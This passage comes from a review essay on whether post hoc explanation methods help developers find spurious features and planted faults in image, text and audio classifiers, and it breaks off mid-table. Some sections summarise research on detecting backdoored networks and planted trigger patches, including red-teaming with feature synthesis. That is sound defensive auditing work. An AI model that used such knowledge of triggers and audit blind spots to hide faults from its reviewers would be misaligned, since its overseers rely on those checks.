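Rank agreement also requires each shared feature to be in the same position, and sign agreement requires it to have the same sign. The other three measures combine these requirements or compare the order of features the user has chosen.

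One study compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods. On a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs divided into patches, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between two of the gradient methods was 0.001 when they ranked individual pixels.

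Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. At x = 0.4 in the example above, the gradient is positive and SHAP's score is negative, and both are correct because they measure different things. But a developer may not know what each method measures. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

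A single method's explanations can also vary when a model is retrained. *Signal or noise?* trained several networks to classify heart recordings, changing only the random numbers used in training. All were accurate, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. The maps may differ because the networks follow different rules, as equally accurate models can. If so, a developer who retrains a model before release cannot assume that the old explanations still apply.

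### Explanations that follow the output

Suppose a model diagnoses disease from lesions on X-rays that also show a tag. An explanation might attribute the diagnosis to the tag because the two occur together, even though erasing the tag would not change the diagnosis. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, call this explanatory inversion. They measure it with a score that rises as the explanation depends more on the output and as it departs further from the true relation between inputs and output.

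The team used synthetic data, so they knew which features mattered. They also added a spurious feature only at test time, so the model could not have learned to use it. LIME and SHAP both showed inversion on tables, images and text, particularly when there were spurious correlations. This is worrying because developers hope these methods will reveal spurious correlations. Nobody had designed the models to deceive an explanation method, although it is possible to do so.

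To reduce inversion, Tan and colleagues change the inputs, run the model again and check whether the output responds as the explanation implies. This reduced inversion by only 1.8% on average, so repairing explanations this way may be less useful than testing the specific claim a developer cares about.

### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of post hoc explanation can accept most of this evidence. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied heat maps for programs that had learned to play Atari games. They found that researchers often used the maps to support subjective claims that nobody could prove wrong. They proposed treating each claim as a hypothesis and testing it by changing the relevant part of the game to see whether the program behaved differently. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, want more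 explanation methods for questioning models and finding bugs, which they distinguish from explanations that serve people's other needs. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model.

DeGrave and colleagues did this when they swapped the side markers that their heat maps had highlighted. Their conclusion did not depend on the maps being faithful, because the swaps would have shown if the maps were wrong about the markers. SHAP's 69% in Zhou and colleagues' experiment is not enough to prove that a model uses a watermark, but it could easily prompt someone to test for one. Zhou and colleagues also suggest trying an explanation method on a model known to use a particular feature before relying on the method for the real model.

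If a test has to confirm every finding, as this defence assumes, an explanation alone is not evidence that a model is faulty, and a company can't use one to show a regulator that its model is sound. There are also easier ways to get ideas about what to test, such as using CheckList's short list of abilities.

The defence also works much better for invented faults than for hidden ones. An invented fault leads a developer to run one unnecessary test. But if the explanation hides a fault by giving the tag a score of zero, as in the lesion example, the developer has no reason to run the test that would have found the fault. The risk may be greater for language models, since *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that SHAP's scores for sparse autoencoder features only moderately indicated which features mattered and gave almost no indication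 of the direction of their effect.

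## Can an explanation reveal a fault nobody suspected?

Before release, a developer doesn't know whether a model has a fault or what it might be. In many experiments on explanations, the researchers already know the fault. Zhou and colleagues, for example, planted a watermark and then measured how much attribution fell on it. An explanation that does well in such an experiment can confirm a suspected fault, but it may not help anyone notice an unexpected one. The discovery of the source tag on the horse pictures shows that people sometimes find faults they weren't looking for, but one example can't show how often this happens.

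Julius Adebayo, then at MIT, led two studies in which researchers planted faults, checked whether explanations reflected them, and asked people whether they would recommend the faulty models.

### Birds, dogs and backgrounds

In their 2020 debugging study, Adebayo and colleagues pasted every bird in a set of photographs onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on these pictures could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds, though it may also have learned about the animals.

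The researchers used structural similarity to compare heat maps from 15 feature attribution methods with an ideal map that highlighted only the background. The score is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for two random ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, so most heat maps put weight on the background.

The methods did worse on other planted faults. After flipping 10% of the training labels, the researchers compared the heat maps for mislabelled pictures with those from a network trained on the correct labels. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so a developer would see nothing odd in a mislabelled picture's heat map. When the researchers reset the upper layers of a network to random values, the heat maps from Guided Backpropagation and several related methods hardly changed, as in the earlier randomisation tests. Heat maps for pictures of clothing sometimes looked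 much the same whether the network had trained on clothing or on something else, such as handwritten digits.

The team then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and one of three kinds of heat map, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). SmoothGrad, one of the three, averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. The table gives the median ratings.

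| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the model with wrong labels, models with a reset top layer, and models shown breeds they had not been trained on. They said this was mainly because the predictions were wrong, which they could have seen without a heat map. The model that relied on the background is the important case because its fault need not produce wrong predictions. Most participants noticed that its heat maps did not highlight what they expected, but their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended it.

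Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a method may reflect a spurious feature without leading people to a reliable decision. That conclusion is fair, although two of the three methods had a median rating of 2 instead of 4, which is a large difference. Everyone saw heat maps, so the study can't show how people would have rated the models without them. The researchers also point out that people may have relied on the predictions because they can recognise dogs. They could not have checked a diagnosis from an X-ray as easily.

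### Planting a fault and proving it is there

The second study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), specifically examines faults that the user does not know about. It describes a hypothetical engineer who has to check a network for detecting knee arthritis. The engineer does not know that the network relies on a hospital tag.

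The experiments used three planted spurious features: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background, which is hard to notice. Each appeared in the training images of only one class. The tasks were to estimate age group from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and identify dog breeds.

To make sure that a model relied on the planted feature, they defined a spurious score. If class j is the one that had the feature in training, the score is

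P( model predicts j after the feature is added | model did not predict j before )

Suppose a model assigns 200 untagged hand X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty". If the researchers paste the tag onto all of them and the model then assigns 180 to "pre-puberty", its score is 180/200 = 0.9. They called a model faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the features, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three features and every class. Pasting on the tag is a counterfactual edit, so the researchers established the fault by testing the model's behaviour and then asked whether explanations would have revealed it.

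They measured how well heat maps did this by comparing them in four ways.

| Measure | Heat maps compared | A good method scores |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Faulty model on tagged images, with an ideal map showing only the tag | High |
| Unknown signal (the "cause-for-concern" measure) | Faulty and sound models, both on untagged images | Low |
| False alarm | Faulty and sound models, both on tagged images | Low |
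| False alarm, ideal map | Sound model on tagged images, with the ideal map | Low |

The unknown-signal measure covers the case where a developer sees only images without the tag. If the faulty model's heat maps look just like a sound model's, the developer has no reason to suspect a fault.

### What the heat maps revealed

These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays. The researchers treat a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

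| Method | Known signal | Unknown signal | False alarm | False alarm, ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when it was in the image and the model relied on it. They did much worse with the blurred background, where the known-signal scores for hand X-rays were only 0.13 to 0.21. Even a developer who suspected the blur would have found little sign of it in the explanations.

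The false alarms are just as serious. Heat maps for models without the fault also highlighted the tag, although adding it hardly ever changed those models' predictions. On the dog photographs, these models' gradient maps matched the ideal map slightly better (0.76) than those of faulty models (0.71). A developer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it.

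Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag. Their figures clearly support this only for Guided Backpropagation, where the similarity between the faulty and sound models' heat maps scored between 0.64 and 0.75 on the three tasks. The other methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak or nearly weak similarity on the researchers' scale. With those methods, the faulty models' heat maps therefore looked different from the sound models', even on images without a tag.

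A developer might still not have noticed the fault. Heat maps can change when a network is retrained, as they did for the heart-recording networks, so a value such as 0.37 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the heat maps of two fault-free models would be. A developer with only one model also has nothing to compare it with.

The unknown-signal measure is also often too pessimistic about the developer's position, because a developer who doesn't know about a tag may still see pictures that have one. About a fifth of the horse pictures that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined had a source tag, so a person who looked at heat maps for ten random horse pictures would have had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of seeing at least one with a tag. Recognising it as a sign of a fault would have been harder, especially if heat maps highlight tags in sound models too.

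### Concepts and training examples

The study tested two other kinds of explanation. The first was concept-based explanation, using the method that Kim and colleagues had demonstrated with zebras and stripes. When the researchers supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, the concept's score showed that the faulty model relied on it, and the method raised no false alarms on sound models. It missed the blur even when they tested for it.

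When Adebayo and colleagues tested only the medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for faulty and sound models did not differ significantly, so the scores did not reveal the problem with the tag. Software can propose concepts by cutting images into segments, but the software they tried isolated the tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

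Training-point influence had a similar limitation. When the researchers chose an X-ray with a tag, more of the top-ranked training examples for a faulty model also had tags. But a developer would have to choose such an X-ray and then notice what the examples had in common. One common quality check even made faulty models look better. It measures the share of top-ranked examples from the same class as the input, and this share rose when a model relied on a feature that only one class had.

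### What 200 people decided

The researchers then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious features. Participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale as in 2020, using SmoothGrad, concept scores, training-point influence or, in a control condition, only the predictions.

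| Median rating | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point influence | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among people who had not been told about possible spurious features, each of the three kinds of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference from the control. Adebayo and colleagues still describe this as a failure, because 3 is the middle of the scale and doesn't show that people rejected the model. The median fell below 3 only among people who had the concept scores and knew about possible spurious features.

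The researchers also write that an effective explanation should make people less likely to recommend a faulty model. By that weaker standard, SmoothGrad and the concept scores had some success with people who didn't know about the fault, because the faulty model's rating fell while the sound model's stayed at 4. Training-point influence did not succeed, because it lowered both models' ratings equally.

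The right standard depends on what happens after the rating. If a company releases a model unless someone objects, a rating of 3 lets the faulty model through. If doubt leads a developer to run more tests, a drop of one point could be useful. The study measured only the decision to recommend, and a median rating does not show whether the people with doubts had identified the right feature. The study is therefore good evidence that these explanations are unsafe as the last check before release, but weaker evidence that they are useless earlier.

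A warning alone did not help either. People who were warned about possible spurious features but saw only predictions rated the faulty model 4 and the sound one 3. This matters for studies that report better results from informed participants, such as the students who reviewed concepts for Enouen and Galhotra. The students' instructions included the story of a model that recognised wolves by snow.

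Bad explanations may also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study of 1,150 online participants in which uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than they were with no explanation.

### Software can see what people cannot

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), from the company Tenyks and the universities of Cambridge and Toronto, challenged the way the 2022 study measured explanations. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, they object that each kind of explanation needs its own measure of similarity, so the results can't be compared across kinds. They also built an artificial "ideal" heat map that always revealed a planted stripe and a "random" one made of noise. On the known-signal measure, the ideal map scored 1.000 and the random map 0.965. On the unknown-signal measure, the random map scored higher, with 0.996 against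 0.991.

A measure that barely separates perfect explanations from noise isn't much use. But the problem may depend on the images and on how the researchers scaled the maps, because Adebayo and colleagues found similarities close to zero for random images in their setting.

Cardozo and colleagues replace similarity with a test of whether a classifier can detect if an explanation came from a faulty model.

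1. Train 100 faulty models and 100 sound ones for each planted feature.
2. Generate explanations from 70 models of each kind, and train the classifier to tell them apart.
3. Test the classifier on explanations from the remaining 60 models, using new images.

The score is the classifier's accuracy, so 50% means that it found nothing useful. The idea comes from information theory. The loss of the best possible classifier would be

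loss = 1 − D(explanations from faulty models, explanations from sound models)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits if the two sets of explanations have identical distributions and 1 bit if they never overlap. Real classifiers usually fell short of this ideal, so the researchers used accuracy instead.

Researchers added a small square, a stripe or random noise to images from two collections of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. They used Integrated Gradients to produce the heat maps.

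| Explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps, dSprites | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| Training-point influence, dSprites | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% |
| Concepts, dSprites | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% |
| Heat maps, 3dshapes | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Training-point influence, 3dshapes | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| Concepts, 3dshapes | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

Every result is above 50%. On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even when the heat maps came from images that lacked the planted feature and belonged to classes that had never had it. The explanations therefore contained information about the fault in the situation where Adebayo and colleagues found a developer would get no warning.

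But Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that those heat maps show no obvious sign a person could use. The classifier also had an advantage over a developer, because it had learned from 140 models labelled as faulty or not, and all the faulty ones had the same kind of fault. A developer has one model, no label and no examples of the fault. The experiment doesn't test whether a classifier trained to recognise the effects of a stripe would also recognise those of a tag.

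A company could plant many faults in copies of its own model and train a detector on them. The detector might catch common faults automatically, but somebody would still have to think of each fault before planting it. Until a detector works on kinds of fault that were absent from its training, these results show only that the explanations contain information about the fault, not that a person reading them would learn of it.

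### Comparing a suspect with twelve sound models

Both of these disputes would be easier to settle with a measure of how much heat maps vary among sound models. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, provide one. They trained 12 sound networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, changing only the random numbers used in training. They compared these with 24 abnormal networks, using the ratio

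anomaly score = (average distance from the suspect's heat map to the sound models' heat maps) / (average distance between the sound models' heat maps)

Earlier research had found that this distance agrees well with human judgements of similarity. A score well above 1 means that the suspect model differs from the sound models more than they differ from each other. A method detected an abnormal network if that network's average score over 50 images was higher than every sound network's.

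Ten of the networks were highly abnormal, for example because they had trained on very noisy images, and most of these had noticeably lower accuracy. The other 14 had subtler faults. Six had a backdoor, meaning that a particular pattern in an image makes the model give wrong answers. Four had trained on pictures with the class number printed in the corner, three had trained without any images from one of the classes, and one had trained on photographs with blurred faces. Besides heat maps, the researchers tested Caricatures, a method that draws an exaggerated picture of what a layer of the network responds to.

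| Networks detected | Stark (10) | Backdoor (6) | Class number (4) | Missing class (3) | Blurred faces (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GradCAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided GradCAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No method detected more than half of the subtle faults. Integrated Gradients caught every network trained with class numbers but only one with a backdoor, and Caricatures did almost the reverse. A developer who did not know what kind of fault to expect could not have known which method to choose.

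Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made the test easy. Real models differ in more than the random numbers used in training, and few developers have a dozen sound copies to compare with. A method's failure on such an easy test is therefore strong evidence against it, though a pass would prove little.

Some of the faults that all five methods missed were also easy to find in other ways. For example, a network trained without any pictures of a class gets every test picture of that class wrong. This hardly changes its overall accuracy, because there are 999 other classes, but a table of accuracy by class would show the fault.

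The researchers also tested whether the scores were highest for the images that a faulty network handled abnormally. The heat maps picked out images with backdoor patterns almost perfectly. For missing classes, most results were close to chance.

### When the fault is in plain view

Explanations do better when the spurious feature is visible in the image and the model certainly relies on it. *Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) tested this on chest X-rays, with models that detect an enlarged heart. The researchers added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction to between 20% and 100% of the positive training images, and left the negative ones unchanged. The test images followed the same pattern, so the models became more accurate as they relied more on the added feature.

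They compared five post hoc methods with Attri-Net, an interpretable model that first draws a map for each disease and then uses simple logistic regression on the maps to make its prediction. Their main measure was

sensitivity = (pixels of the planted feature that are among the 10% with the highest scores) / (all pixels of the planted feature)

SHAP and Attri-Net did best. SHAP was extremely good at finding tags but did poorly on the bright lines, which only Attri-Net highlighted in a way people could interpret. Attri-Net's result gives some support to Rudin's preference for interpretable models, in a task with images rather than tables. Guided Backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the model had learned to use the planted feature. This fits the false alarms in the 2022 study, where the same method scored highest for known signals.

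Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP and Attri-Net can reliably identify faulty behaviour, but their test supports a narrower claim. They scored only images on which adding the planted feature reversed the prediction, and they knew which pixels to check. Nobody had to look at a heat map and decide whether something was wrong. The researchers say that experiments with people would be the ultimate test.

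Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, got worse results from a similar test. They planted small picture patches that made a network misclassify images in a particular way, such as a smiley face that made it label an image as a bullfrog. They then ran 16 attribution methods on images that contained a patch and measured how closely each heat map matched the patch's location. An edge detector did about as well as many of the methods. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector.

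Denain and Steinhardt interpret these results more favourably, noting that most of the methods roughly located the patch. This would help a developer who needs to know where to look. But if an edge detector can also find the patch, a method's success in finding it is not evidence that the method has revealed anything about the network.

### Faults that are missing from the data

Casper and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a heat map can only highlight something that is in the image. If a smiley face makes a network fail and none of the developer's images contains one, no heat map will reveal the problem, however faithful it is.

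They therefore tested feature synthesis, which creates images instead of explaining existing ones. In one version, the software starts with a random patch, pastes it onto many photographs, and adjusts it step by step to make the network more confident in a chosen answer. If a smiley face triggers the answer "bullfrog", the finished patch may look like one.

The researchers planted 12 triggers in one network. Four were patches, four were visual styles such as the texture of elephant skin, and four were ordinary objects such as a fork, which made the network output "cicada". They then surveyed 1,000 people to test seven existing synthesis methods and two new ones. Each group of 100 saw images from one method, or from all nine together, and tried to pick the true trigger from eight options.

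Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. People did considerably better with the best methods, but no method helped them choose correctly more than half the time on average. No method worked for the visual styles. People did best when they saw the images from all nine methods together, though the margin was not statistically significant.

A developer would have a harder task than these participants. The participants chose from a list that always included the right option, and the researchers had generated the images for a network answer they knew was affected. A developer would not know which of the network's 1,000 possible answers had a hidden trigger. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, so real faults may be harder to find.

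One of their new methods found faults that nobody had planted. It creates an artificial patch that fools the network, then searches 265,457 natural images for ones that the network represents similarly, and keeps those that also fool it. In an ordinary ImageNet classifier, it found that adding a picture of a cat to an envelope could make the network label it "carton", and that adding young children to a tandem bicycle could make the network label it "tricycle". This is closer to what a developer hopes to discover. The network's activations guide the search, but the method accepts a result only after a behavioural test, so nobody has to trust an explanation.

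### From heat maps to words

People may also miss a fault because they have to compare many heat maps and work out what the highlighted parts have in common. Language models can now do some of this work. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, applied this idea to models that recognise sounds.

The researchers chose five target sounds and paired each with another that often accompanies it. For applause, they trained one model on recordings with laughter and another on recordings without it. To explain a prediction, their software masks short segments of a recording, measures how the output changes, and keeps only the most important tenth. Six audio-language models describe what remains. A text model then looks for descriptions that recur across 30 recordings of the same class and are absent from other classes.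 It keeps a concept only if at least three of the six audio-language models support it.

The researchers established separately which models had learned a shortcut, by testing each one on recordings with and without the accompanying sound. The table gives the average of each model's recall on the target sound and its recall on everything else.

| Target and accompanying sound | Recall with it | Recall without it | Concepts found |
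|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter, applause |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

Four of the models had each learned a shortcut, and the software clearly named three of these shortcuts without any hint about what to look for. For the fourth, it produced only "continuous sound", which a person would have to investigate by listening. It did not mention clocks for the dog model, which had not learned to rely on them. This suggests that the software was not just listing the sounds in the training recordings.

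These results are more encouraging than those of the 2022 study, but the test was small, and the researchers knew which concepts counted as correct. The model trained on applause without laughter produced "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion" alongside "applause". Bolaños and colleagues traced "beep" to music that the software had cut short, and "explosion" to audio models that misidentified the applause. They regard finding such background sounds as a strength, because a model might really depend on them, but a developer would need to check each one.

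Similar tools have found spurious features that no researcher had planted. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes a tool which found that a classifier of written chest X-ray reports associated the phrase "chest examination" with healthy patients. Doctors who find a disease usually name it, while reports on healthy patients often just say that the examination showed no problems. When the researchers added the phrase to every report, the share of reports with a disease that the classifier recognised fell by only 2.2%.

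Somebody still has to decide which of the discovered concepts are faults. "Male speech" is clearly irrelevant to recognising a car, but it may take a doctor to tell whether a feature of an X-ray is relevant. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), which combines semi-automated searches for spurious features with repairs, warns that dealing with such features often requires experts to do a lot of labelling.

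## Do developers find more faults, or find them faster?

An explanation that contains a clear sign of a fault doesn't help a developer who misreads it or never looks at it. So researchers have interviewed developers, watched them use explanation tools, and in a few cases timed them.

### How practitioners use explanations

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanations. Most of them struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs, and some hoped that explanations would narrow down the cause. One also thought that a model with 60 features might work equally well with five.

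The other 30 or so described how their organisations already used explanations. Feature attribution was by far the most common kind, usually with Shapley values. The main users were engineers and data scientists who checked models before release. They compared an explanation with their own expectations, or with an expert's, and investigated when the two differed. Nobody reported deploying a method that explains a model as a whole.

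The interviews do not show how many faults engineers find with explanations. Most of the organisations in the second group belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they may use explanations more than a typical company does.

Developers of image models seem to use a narrow range of explanation methods. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, asked 18 practitioners how they would decide whether a hypothetical classifier of rooms was ready for release. Heat maps were almost the only explanation method anyone mentioned. Some practitioners used them to look for irrelevant features, and others glanced at a few as a final check. Most also used them to show clients or colleagues how well a model worked.

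When these practitioners suspected a cause, they usually changed the data or the model, retrained it and looked for an improvement. Only three tested their suspicion more directly, for example by covering part of an image and checking whether the output changed. Balayn and colleagues point out that such a test is probably more efficient than retraining a model for every guess.

Five engineers interviewed for *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) considered heat maps indispensable but found it exhausting to search for a model's weaknesses with them.

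### Looking for faults in a bird classifier

In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave practitioners a wider choice of explanations. They trained a model to classify ten bird species and planted several faults in it. For example, every training picture of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus and no other training picture did, so the model learned to identify the species by the cactus.

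Eighteen practitioners each spent an hour with the model. The interface showed them the model's mistakes, heat maps for individual pictures, and written lists of the features the model used for each species. They could also search for a particular feature.

Participants identified 3.5 faults on average. Each fault counted as one if the participant also suggested a sensible repair, and as half if not. The average may overstate how much the tools helped, because the researchers discussed four particular failures with participants after letting them explore freely. Three experienced participants found fewer than two faults each, partly because they did not want to look for faults by examining the model's features. The researchers left those three out of their charts.

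The participants mostly started from the model's visible mistakes and did not think to look for correct answers reached for the wrong reasons unless the researchers prompted them. Some found such cases by accident while investigating a mistake, and others noticed a suspicious feature, such as water, in the lists. Participants therefore often had suitable explanations on the screen but did not use them to look for the faults where explanations are most useful.

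Some participants also blamed the wrong feature after looking at only a few pictures, then proposed repairs that would not have worked. All participants worked with explanations, so the study can't show whether 3.5 faults is more than they would have found by other means.

### Misreading the standard tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of two popular tools. Six used an additive model, which they could interpret from its curves, and five used SHAP to explain a black-box model. Both models used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise and asked a question about each.

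| Problem | People who noticed it |
|---|---|
| For 10% of high earners, the age had been replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| The data might be too old for use today | 10 of 11 |
| One kind of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two features recorded the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours were grouped into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified people were too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

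Participants noticed between two and three of the six problems on average, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at an average of 5.6 out of 7.

The false ages produced a spike in predicted income at 38. One person using the additive model saw the spike and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The explanation was accurate and the fault was visible, but this person took the chart as a reason to believe the pattern. Others trusted the tools because they were public and widely used.

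Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw the real charts. The rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important and vice versa.

People who saw the scrambled charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they did pay some attention to the content. But they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data or the model, and they rated the model just as ready for release. Across all groups, about two-thirds of participants rated the model favourably for release. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction meant. More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were less willing to release the model.

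The additive model did better than SHAP in this survey. People read its charts more accurately, with less effort, and they doubted the model more when the charts were scrambled. These results give some behavioural support to Rudin's preference for interpretable models. Caruana, who helped develop these additive models, was on the research team, but the team registered its comparisons before analysing the results.

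The data scientists missed a lot while using explanations, but neither part of the study included people without a tool, so the results don't show whether the explanations were the cause.

### Seeing how a model works and catching its mistakes

In a series of experiments, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) showed 3,800 participants estimates of apartment prices from models that gave identical outputs. The models differed in how many features they used and in whether participants could see how the model combined those features.

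As Kaur and colleagues describe the results, people found it easier to predict the output of a model with few features, but neither the number of features nor how much of the model's workings they could see affected how willing they were to follow it. Seeing too much of the workings made people more likely to accept the model's mistakes, apparently because they couldn't take it all in.

This counts against the argument that a developer would see a hospital tag if it were in the model. Someone busy following the arithmetic may not ask whether the result is sensible. But the participants were judging individual estimates, not reviewing a model before release. A developer who reads the whole model once, without having to decide each case, might notice more.

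In the study of 1,150 online participants mentioned earlier, Colin and colleagues (2022) found that heat maps from some attribution methods helped people predict a biased classifier's decisions, though the benefit varied widely from task to task. This is related to finding faults, because someone who learns to predict that a model will answer "wolf" whenever there is snow has understood the fault. However, the experiment measured only those predictions, and a developer also has to decide that the pattern is a fault and act on it.

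### Less time and worse answers

The clearest evidence on speed comes from *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), which divided 119 machine learning practitioners among five set-ups. The control group had an ordinary programming notebook with no explanation tool. Two groups also had fixed charts, from either an additive model or SHAP. The last two had interactive dashboards, made by Microsoft and Google, that let them change inputs and compare cases.

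Everyone explored the same data and answered the same questions about it and the model. The questions resembled this one: if a model predicts that a Titanic passenger survived, what is the smallest change to the passenger's details that would reverse the prediction? Raising the age from 37 to 70 would not work for this passenger, who was travelling first class, although it sounds plausible because older passengers were less likely to survive.

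People with fixed charts spent a fifth as long on the task as the control group, and their answers were 17% less accurate. They therefore gave about four times as many correct answers per hour (5 × 0.83 ≈ 4.2), which is an improvement if only output matters. A developer checking a medical model would usually prefer to take longer and get more accurate answers.

Kaur and colleagues explain the result with bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. A chart quickly gives them such an answer, and they stop looking. People who used the interactive dashboards, which the researchers had hoped would encourage more careful thought, also gave inaccurate answers, put in more mental effort and found the tools harder to use. People who answered accurately tended to be less confident and more sceptical.

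The study included practitioners and a proper control group, so it is more informative about speed than most of the others. However, its questions tested whether people understood the data and the model, not whether they could find a planted fault.

Explanations can speed people up or slow them down. In *OpenHEXAI*, Ma, Lai and colleagues (2024) measured how long 371 people took to make credit or criminal justice decisions with a model's help. Compared with people who saw only the model's prediction, those who also saw SHAP's explanations took 37% less time per decision on the credit data but 18% more on the criminal justice data. On the credit data, they were also more accurate (76% against 62%). People who saw LIME's explanations took 35% more time on the credit data, though these times varied a lot, and 14% less on the criminal justice data. But the participants were using a model to make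 decisions, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly a developer would find a fault in it.

Explanations may make debugging more efficient when people can correct them. Todd Kulesza and colleagues (2015) developed explanatory debugging, in which a program shows the reasons for each prediction and the user corrects those reasons. They reported that their participants corrected mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people who used a traditional learning system. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites their work as evidence that people become better at debugging when their idea of how a model behaves matches what it does. However, explanatory debugging is meant for ordinary users who adapt a program to their own needs, and developers can rarely correct a large neural network's reasons so directly.

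### A tool that names the faulty component

A newer tool, DEFault++, goes beyond showing developers evidence and tells them what is probably wrong. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool, which is built for transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. It looks for programming errors that leave a model running but make it behave badly.

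The tool measures how each component of the network behaves during training. A classifier trained on deliberately broken models then uses these measurements to predict whether there is a fault, which component it affects and what caused it. The tool also reports which groups of measurements most favoured that cause over the next most likely one.

To test whether this helps people, the researchers recruited 21 participants with experience of transformers. Each participant read descriptions of four real faults, with material such as logs and model outputs, and chose a repair for each. They also saw the tool's diagnosis for two of the faults. The researchers varied which two, so that they could compare results for the same fault with and without the diagnosis. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

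| Fault | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Confidence without | Confidence with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
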